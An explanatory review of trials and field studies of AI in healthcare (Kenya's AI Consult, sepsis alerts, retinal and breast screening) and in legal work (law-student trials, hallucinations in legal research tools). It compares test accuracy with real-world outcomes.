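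The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a hospital or emergency department, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family doctors from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event. The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 consultations.

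| Outcome | Adjusted odds ratio, with AI versus without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More appropriate diagnosis | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| More appropriate treatment plan | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| More comprehensive notes | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
| Treatment failure | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The first three ratios are substantial. If 70% of diagnoses were appropriate without AI, an odds ratio of 1.74 would mean that about 80% were appropriate with it. But the trial did not show a clear effect on treatment failure. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, and the interval for the adjusted ratio includes 1.

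Some measures of the care itself also did not improve. Officers with AI Consult were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever, and they diagnosed new high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults checked, compared with 5.5% without AI. Neither difference was statistically significant, and few patients had a fever high enough to be included in the antibiotic measure. Still, these measures depend less on a reviewer's impression of the notes than the panel's ratings do. The software also let officers copy suggestions into their notes, so some treatment plans may have improved more in the notes than in the care patients received.

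One measure of care, antibiotic spending, did improve slightly. It was 15 cents per patient lower with AI (4 to 25 cents), while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. These figures exclude the cost of building and maintaining the tool.

### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw treatment failure rate was slightly higher with AI (odds ratio 1.08), and the AI group had eight more failures. The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests a benefit. NPR's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures refers to this adjusted estimate.

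Adjusting for clinic can reverse a result if clinics with sicker patients contribute more patients to one group than to the other. In this invented example, AI cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 10 of 250 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 2 of 250 (0.8%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,250 (2.7%) | 20 of 1,250 (1.6%) |

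The AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients came from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

The trial's groups were similar in age, sex and diagnosis, but their patients were distributed very differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and officer. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman, that would explain the reversal, but the paper's tables don't list failures by clinic. A few officers with unusually many failures could have had a similar effect.

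The adjusted result is a better guide than the raw totals, which partly reflect differences between clinics. However, it depends on a statistical model fitted to few data, only 196 failures spread across 103 officers. The estimates favoured AI in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. The method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so clinics with few failures will mostly agree with the others.

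### Why the trial does not rule out a benefit

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that AI Consult's effect was between 13 fewer and 1 more treatment failures per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is quite possible. They had planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which was a lot to expect from a tool that only offers advice.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

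*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

patients in each group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates without and with AI. For a 23% fall, from 2.0% to 1.54%, *n* is about 12,900. The trial's planners allowed for clustering by increasing the sample by half, which would bring this to more than 19,000 patients per group. The trial analysed about 4,700 per group. If AI Consult really did cut failures by 23%, a trial of that size would have had less than a 30% chance of producing a statistically significant result.

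The true effect could easily be smaller than 23%. If every treatment failure resulted from a treatment error, and AI Consult prevented 13% of errors, as in the 2025 study, regardless of severity, failures would fall from 2.0% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take about 43,000 patients per group, or roughly 142,000 in total with the planners' allowances for clustering and dropout. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that a large enough trial would need about 139,000 people, but NPR does not give the assumptions behind this number.

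Most errors that reviewers find in records do not lead to treatment failure. Reviewers in the 2025 study found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, while only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Many people who visit a primary care clinic would recover whatever treatment they received, which is one reason even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly, according to trial researcher Alastair Denniston in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

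Some benefits would also take longer than 14 days to appear. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, and if an officer catches a child's heart defect early, the child may not look any healthier within two weeks.

The trial also had few serious events, which limits what it can show about harm. Seventeen patients without AI and 14 with it died or went to hospital. The odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94, so AI could have greatly reduced the odds or almost doubled them. The paper calls the tool safe in its abstract but says in its discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

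Two other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. An earlier version of AI Consult was available across the clinics in 2024, so many officers in the group without AI had probably used it. If they had learned from it, they would have provided better care than officers who had never used it. Researchers also lost track of 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the other. These were only about 1% of patients, but there were so few treatment failures that the result could change if the missing patients did unusually well or badly.

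### What clinicians do with the advice

In the trial, the panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The advice could help patients only if officers acted on it. They fully followed it in 19.5% of cases, partly followed it in 57.3% and did not follow it in 23.2%.

The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). Officers rejected the advice in 232 cases and fully followed it in 195, so they must have partly followed it in at least 289 of the unjustified cases. The reviewers did not see the patients, though, and officers may have had good reasons that were not recorded.

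A rough calculation shows how the losses add up. The number of treatment failures prevented per 1,000 patients is about

1,000 × *a* × *q* × *f* × *d*,

where *a* is the share of visits with a red alert, *q* the share of alerts with good advice, *f* the share of good advice that officers fully follow and *d* the chance that following it prevents a failure. By the end of the 2025 study, about 35% of visits in the AI group triggered a red alert at the first check. Take that figure for *a*, 0.918 for *q*, 0.195 for *f* and an invented 2% for *d*. The tool would then prevent only 1.3 failures per 1,000 patients. If officers followed all the good advice, it would prevent 6.4. The first figure is somewhat too low because it gives no credit for partly following the advice.

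Coaching may make the tool more effective. At the start of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then had colleagues promote the tool at each clinic, coached officers individually and showed them how their use compared with others'. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group but stayed at about 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was also larger after 1 March than in the first month (12.7% versus 4.3%). But Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable in the meantime, so coaching can't explain all of the improvement. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better test of ordinary use but perhaps not of what the tool could achieve.

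During the first month of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not tell whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. In the group without AI, a young adult with chest pain died. The software had also generated red alerts for that patient, but did not show them to clinicians in that group. The reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable.

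Following more of the advice helps only if clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 that used the earlier version of AI Consult, which gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Nearly all of the advice followed local guidelines, but officers changed nothing in 62% of cases. The model made a potentially harmful recommendation in 115 cases (7.8%), and officers fully or partly adopted 67 of these. The tool reduced the risk in only about a fifth of the cases where the officer's original notes posed one.

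This comparison is a little unfair to the officers, since the model may not have addressed every risk in the original notes. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice, but the officers' judgement was clearly an incomplete safeguard.

### Nigerian doctors who had seen the patients

Reviewers who see only a record can't know what the clinician failed to ask or write down. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026), a study at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan, received advice from a language model and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient. Later, the doctor rated the worker's two plans without knowing which one the worker had revised with AI. The study involved 660 visits, but because of a software error, only 491 had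 properly randomised ratings.

The patients were real, but the AI-assisted plans never affected their care. The study therefore measured the quality of decisions but could not measure effects on health.

The health workers reported that the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The doctors saw much less improvement. The tool cut the share of plans with a missing medicine from 38.3% to 35.8%, but it did not reduce wrong diagnoses or unnecessary medicines, and it led to more tests that the doctors considered useless.

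Three academic doctors also reviewed the records of 59 patients, with two of them assessing each case. They were far more positive than the doctors who had treated those patients.

| Who judged the plans | Plans with an error before AI advice | Change after AI advice (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Academic doctors, 59 patients | 63% | −16 points (−24 to −7) |
| Treating doctors, same 59 patients | 93% | −4 points (−13 to +6) |
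| Treating doctors, all rated patients | 64% | −1 point (−4 to +2) |

The intervals overlap, so part of the disagreement could be chance. The 59 patients were also unusual, because Abaluck and colleagues chose cases where the treating doctor had rated the original plan as very harmful or thought the AI advice made a big difference. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic doctors valued the extra treatment more than the treating doctors did. The academic doctors had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the treating doctors may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep taking the medicine.

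Laboratory tests provided an objective check. After the AI advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests, only one of which was positive, although 11% of the patients screened had anaemia. They ordered 15 more tests for urinary infections, again with one positive. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative. The advice prevented some unnecessary malaria tests but did little to find patients who were ill, and it did not significantly reduce wrong treatment for the three conditions.

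The quality of the advice was part of the problem. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. GPT-5 classified 53% of these as bringing the plan closer to the doctor's and 35% as moving it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first group and 34% of the second, so they were barely able to tell the two groups apart. A doctor's plan isn't always right, but the doctors had much more training than the health workers.

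Better information helped the model only a little. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the doctor's description of the patient instead of the health worker's, its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have made the plan less like the doctor's.

The Nigerian results are a reason to be cautious about the better-rated notes in Kenya, because reviewers in Kenya also worked from records. But the workers, patients and tools were different, and reviewers in Kenya rated over 90% of the red alerts as good advice, so the Nigerian results don't show that AI Consult's improvements were limited to the notes.

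### Test cases, a live emergency department and patients on their own

Many other trials with clinicians use test cases. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, for example, Everett, Bunning and colleagues studied how 70 clinicians worked with AI on diagnosis. Such trials can cheaply compare ways of using a model, and researchers can count correct answers because they know the diagnosis. But the clinicians have no other patients waiting, and their decisions don't affect anyone's health.

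Live use can reveal problems that test cases miss. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026) describes an early-stage study of SHAKED, a system built from several language models, in a large specialist hospital's emergency department. The hospital introduced it safely, but clinicians used it less and less over the four-week pilot. At Penda, by contrast, use of the earlier version of AI Consult rose between July and September 2024, although officers had to request its advice. In September, its use ranged from about 41% of consultations at one clinic to 81% at another. A four-week pilot or a single clinic could therefore be a poor guide to how much clinicians will use a tool.

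None of this is good evidence about people who ask a chatbot for medical advice on their own. Patients at Penda never saw AI Consult. A trained officer examined them, decided what to write down and could reject the tool's advice. Someone at home has to choose which symptoms to mention and judge the answer without that training. Trials of chatbots that patients use directly are better evidence. Agweyu and colleagues cite two randomised trials of this kind from 2026, one in primary care and the other for patients moving from primary to specialist care.

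## Image readers and risk alerts in hospitals

Hospitals used AI for single tasks, such as reading a scan or estimating one risk, long before they had language models. These tools are easier to evaluate than a chatbot because each has one kind of input and one kind of answer. Researchers have compared test accuracy with live results for a sepsis alert in the US, an eye-screening system in Thailand and breast-screening software in Sweden.

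### A sepsis alert at a new hospital

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above a chosen threshold triggers an alert.

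Researchers usually summarise the accuracy of such a model as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, but sensitivity and specificity do. Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, and specificity is the share of patients without sepsis who don't. Staff also care about the alert burden, the number of alerts they have to deal with.

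*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. The AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of only 33%. It still generated alerts in 6,971 stays (18%), of which only about one in eight involved sepsis. The model also added little to what doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time.

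The move to a new hospital was only part of the problem, because the two AUCs also measured somewhat different things. Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise.

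The model also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after treatment had begun. Such an alert looks accurate in a test on old records but comes too late to help the patient.

### A better model with many false alerts

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, using scores the model produced live. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. The first version, running in the background, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. This time the developer's figures were a fair guide to live accuracy, although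 all four health systems had tuned the model first.

The table shows the results when each health system's threshold is set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

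MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but an alert there was less likely to be right than one in Oregon. The reason is that sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. The share of flagged patients who have sepsis is

*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)),

where *s* is sensitivity, *c* is specificity and *p* is the share of all patients who have sepsis. MetroHealth's specificity was 96%. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, about half of the flagged patients would have had it instead of a fifth.

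The thresholds also differed widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

These figures count each visit once, but the model can trigger an alert every 15 minutes. To catch one case beginning within the next 12 hours, staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports a similar problem with the second version elsewhere. The AUC was 0.86 when calculated per hospital stay but 0.62 when calculated per individual score, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

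The AUC also leaves out some of the patients who most need a warning. The second version can't score patients reliably in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded patients who already had sepsis by then and had no count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

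### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can lead to blindness. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the images to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google developed a system that can read a photograph in less than ten minutes.

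Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, first tested the system on archived photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. It detected 97% of cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for the programme's own graders, but its specificity was slightly lower (96% versus 98%).

Two features of the test made the system look better than it was. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues left out 4,595 of 29,943 photographs because the system, the local grader or both marked them as unreadable. They also had specialists check mainly the photographs on which the system and the grader disagreed, so errors that both made could go unnoticed. When they estimated the effect of checking every photograph, the system's sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%, and the graders' fell to 61%.

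*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) then studied how nurses used the system at 11 Thai clinics. The nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of their photographs. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

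In response, the researchers had eye specialists review the rejected photographs alongside patients' records, so that only patients who needed a referral got one (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

The system was still accurate when it could read the photographs. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a prospective study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. This was apparently the study that Beede and colleagues had worked alongside, in the same deployment that frustrated nurses. The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who also read the images, and specificity was about 95% for both.

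Unreadable photographs were still a problem in India after years of use, when the system had screened about 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 photographs, each from a different patient. The system's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% on readable photographs, but it rejected 20.9% of the sample, while ophthalmologists considered only 13.1% unreadable. It rejected 32.5% of photographs from people over 60.

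Patients in India whose photographs the system rejected also got a referral, so a bad photograph was more likely to cause an unnecessary trip than a missed disease. Every patient in the sample with severe retinopathy would have been referred. But the system rejected 947 photographs, more than the 674 in which it found moderate or worse retinopathy. Brant and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, explain that the company had set a strict quality filter to protect the accuracy of the readings. A developer can thus raise a system's measured sensitivity by making it reject more difficult photographs.

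Approved systems that detect advanced disease at similar rates can also differ widely in how often they raise false alarms. The journal Retinal Physician describes a comparison of eight systems on 201,438 screening visits in London. The systems detected between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most advanced cases, but wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of visits by people with no visible retinopathy. Across England's screening programme, the best system would reduce human graders' caseload by 77% and the worst by 26%.

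None of these studies recorded whether fewer people went blind. In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment on the 2022 Thai study, Yuan and Lee (2022) called wider benefits such as better attendance at referrals "implied but unproven" and warned that patients might not be able to get specialist care afterwards. Retinal Physician also describes a randomised trial of another approach, in young people with diabetes, that gives better evidence on attendance. Everyone offered AI screening on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye-care provider. Much of that benefit probably came from convenience, which patients lose when the system rejects the photograph.

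Google has since partnered with companies that aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with AI-supported reading in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. The software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software's findings when deciding whether to call a woman back.

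| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Specificity was equal, so AI caused no more false alarms. The detection rates in the first row come from an expert panel's *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), which also cites earlier results of the trial showing that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

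Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between screenings, after a clear result. They are a better sign of whether screening works than the number of cancers it finds. The rates HealthDay (2026) reports are 12% lower with AI, but they correspond to only about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the group without it. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to a 19% rise. The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse than two radiologists on this measure, and it succeeded.

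The higher sensitivity is a real difference between the groups, but it doesn't mean that AI prevented a similar share of missed cancers. Sensitivity here is

*D* / (*D* + *I*),

where *D* is the rate of cancers found at screening and *I* the rate of interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. If AI had not reduced interval cancers at all, the extra cancers found at screening would still have raised sensitivity to 78.4%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding more cancers, and some of those might never have caused symptoms.

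The expert panel considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but a small cancer that hasn't spread might have stayed harmless. Epocrates reports that the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive, large or of the more aggressive types, which is better evidence of a benefit. The published results do not show whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

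Tests on archived mammograms would not have predicted these results very precisely. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the version of the software used in the Swedish trial on old Norwegian mammograms. The software gave its highest score to 45.0% of the mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer. In the trial, it prevented an estimated 12% of interval cancers, far fewer than the Norwegian result might have suggested.

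In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) studied mammograms from 429 women with interval cancers. A high score from the software helps only if a radiologist then finds the cancer, so they also checked whether the software had marked the right place and whether two radiologists could see anything there.

Testing the software alone can also underestimate its usefulness. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* compared an AI system with the first radiologist to read each mammogram. At equal specificity, the AI detected 68.3% of cancers and the radiologist 68.6%. This result gave no reason to expect what the Swedish trial found, which was that screening most women with AI and one radiologist detected more cancers than screening with two radiologists.

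### Inputs, staff and outcomes

| | Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan | Thai eye screening | Swedish breast screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between test and live use | Poor: new hospital and a different definition of sepsis | Partial: same national programme, but the test left out unreadable photographs | Good: routine screening mammograms in both |
| What staff did with the output | Not measured | Referred patients with signs of disease and, at first, everyone with a rejected photograph | Read every mammogram, with a second reader for the highest scores |
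| Outcome recorded | Whether the patient developed sepsis | Whether the reading was correct | Cancers found at screening and between screenings |

A better match between test and live use seems to help, since the AUC of Epic's model improved after hospitals tuned it to their own patients. But Epic had also rebuilt the model, so the studies don't show how much the tuning contributed. The staff's role also mattered. Swedish radiologists were trained to judge the same images as the software, while Thai nurses at first had to refer patients whose photographs the software rejected, even if the nurses disagreed with the rejection.

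The Swedish result is also the most convincing because it comes from a randomised trial. The sepsis and Thai studies measured accuracy, so they can't rule out that patients benefited despite the problems. Three tools are far too few to show how often test accuracy carries over to hospitals.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

The arithmetic of false alerts applies to any system that looks for a rare problem, including AI Consult in Kenya.

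Poor inputs may be more dangerous with general-purpose models. The Thai system rejected photographs it couldn't read, so nurses knew there was a problem. General-purpose models have described medical images that nobody gave them, and a busy clinician might not notice the error.

A representative test is also harder to build for a general-purpose model. A hospital can test mammography software on its own past mammograms, which closely resemble the ones the software will read. Doctors can ask a language model almost anything, so a good result on one task is little evidence of how it will do on another. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy. It treats these visual tasks separately from open-ended reasoning, in which a clinician turns scattered information into a diagnosis and a plan.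 The Swedish trial is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot would improve diagnosis.

Trials of this kind are also slow. The Swedish trial began enrolling women in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. Most language models would be obsolete by then, and results for an old version may not apply to its successor. In the Norwegian comparison, the older version of the mammography software gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%, but the share for interval cancers barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

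## AI in legal work

Researchers have also run randomised trials of language models in legal work, but the participants were law students and the clients were invented. The trials measure how quickly the students produce documents and how good those documents are. Evidence about what happens once someone files a document comes mostly from court records.

### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first such trial, run in the summer of 2023. Fifty-nine students at the University of Minnesota Law School completed four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work. They drafted a complaint (the document that starts a lawsuit), a contract between a homeowner and a house painter, a page of an employee handbook, and a memo on whether a client's product needed an allergen warning. One randomly chosen group used GPT-4 for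 the complaint and the contract, and the other used it for the handbook and the memo. Everyone first watched about two hours of training videos on using the model.

One of the researchers graded each task with a fixed rubric, without knowing who had used GPT-4. Students recorded their own time. They received a flat fee, so they had no reason to work slowly.

| Task | Grade without GPT-4 | Grade with GPT-4 | Difference (95% interval) | Change in time |
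|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 3.14 | 3.31 | +0.17 (−0.03 to 0.37) | −24% |
| Contract | 3.00 | 3.24 | +0.24 (0.07 to 0.41) | −32% |
| Handbook | 3.20 | 3.26 | +0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) | −21% |
| Client memo | 2.92 | 2.85 | −0.07 (−0.34 to 0.18) | −12% |

On the four-point grading scale, the gain on the contract was about two-thirds of the step from a B to a B+. It was the only gain in quality that was unlikely to be due to chance. The time savings were clear on all four tasks. The average times add up to about 8.5 hours without GPT-4 and 6.9 hours with it. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, also concluded from an experiment with law students that AI can make legal work more efficient.

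On the complaint and the contract, GPT-4 helped weaker students most. Students who had scored one point higher on another task scored 0.66 points higher on the complaint without GPT-4, but only 0.16 points higher with it. Low scorers tend to do better on their next task with or without GPT-4, so that tendency can't explain the difference.

GPT-4 had already passed a simulated bar exam when students used it to write a memo applying four cases to a client's problem, but it made no clear difference to the quality of their memos. A model's exam score doesn't show how much the model improves the work of people who can already do the task fairly well.

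### Newer models and larger gains

In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) found larger benefits with newer tools. They randomly assigned upper-level law students to complete legal tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI (a legal research tool that looks up sources before it answers), or with no AI. Both tools significantly improved work quality, and productivity rose on five of the six tasks.

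In the published version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, the statistically significant productivity gains ranged from 50% to 130%. The preprint gave ranges of 38% to 115% for Vincent AI and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. Large productivity gains don't require equally large gains in quality. If productivity means quality divided by time, a student whose grade rises by a tenth while working a third less time becomes 65% more productive.

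Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis but also some invented material. Those who used Vincent AI produced about as much invented material as students without AI. Vincent AI's ability to look up sources probably helped, but the tools differed in other ways, so the trial can't show how much of the difference came from that ability.

University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* describes a third trial, with about 100 upper-level students. The trial used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI. In the first stage, students combined several legal sources into an account of the law. Students with AI did this 50% to 70% better than those without it, and they also worked faster.

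Everyone then applied the law to a client's problem without AI, and the students who had used it earlier still did better. Schwarcz, who worked on all three trials, told Law360 that AI had helped these students understand the law (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*). They may also have had better notes. The result is evidence against the worry that using AI at the start of a task immediately weakens students' reasoning, though not against a loss of skill over years.

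In the last stage, everyone revised their memo with AI. Weaker drafts often improved, while stronger ones sometimes got worse. The law school suggests that AI replaced careful thinking in those cases. But no group revised without AI, and grades depend partly on luck, so some of the best drafts would probably have scored lower the second time anyway.

*How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, written by a co-author of the Vincent AI trial for Insurance Thought Leadership, says that skilled lawyers had often taken longer to review and correct AI-assisted work than to do the work themselves. The author thinks newer tools are changing this.

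### What a graded assignment leaves out

Law students' gains from AI may be a poor guide to practising lawyers' gains. Experienced lawyers already write good contracts, so AI may improve theirs less. They may also be better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

The assignments were also tidier than real legal work. Choi and colleagues gave students the legal elements of each claim for the complaint and the relevant cases for the memo. Only the handbook task required legal research. No student had to question a client who had left out facts or negotiate with the other side.

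Blind grading prevents graders from favouring one group, but it can't reveal problems that appear only when someone relies on the document. A contract that earns a B+ may contain a gap that nobody notices until the painter and the homeowner have a dispute. The recorded times also exclude any review after the student hands in the work. GPT-4 saved 22 minutes on the contract, but that saving would disappear if a supervisor had to spend 22 extra minutes checking it.

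In a study by Salinas (2026), law professors chose between answers written by AI systems and answers written by law instructors. Gemini 2.5 Pro won 76% of its comparisons with the instructors, and Google's NotebookLM won 75%. This is good evidence that AI can write answers that professors value, but it doesn't show that a client who followed those answers would do better.

### Research tools that look up the law

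A chatbot with no access to a legal database answers from what it learned in training, and it may invent a plausible case. Legal publishers try to prevent this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a tool searches a database for documents relevant to the question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model then writes an answer with citations.

A legal AI tool's search may find a case from the wrong state, or one that a later court has overruled, because similar wording doesn't make a case relevant. The model may also misread the documents the search finds. When researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that a different judge had decided.

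That example comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such tools between March and May 2024. They registered 202 questions in advance, to avoid picking ones they knew the tools would get wrong, and marked the answers by hand. A second marker checked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original rating 85% of the time.

An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. An answer of "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, is accurate. If it instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it is a hallucination. A "yes" with no citation is incomplete, as is a refusal to answer.

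The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and gives the share of the rest that were hallucinations.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucination | Hallucination, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | 47–50% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Ask Practical Law AI's overall hallucination rate looks low mainly because it gave few complete answers. With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way for Lexis+ AI and six for Westlaw.

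The vendors had promised much more. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero". But both companies defined hallucination narrowly. LexisNexis's claim is true in the sense that its links lead to real documents, and a Thomson Reuters executive seemed to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations. Under these definitions, citing a real but irrelevant case is not a hallucination.

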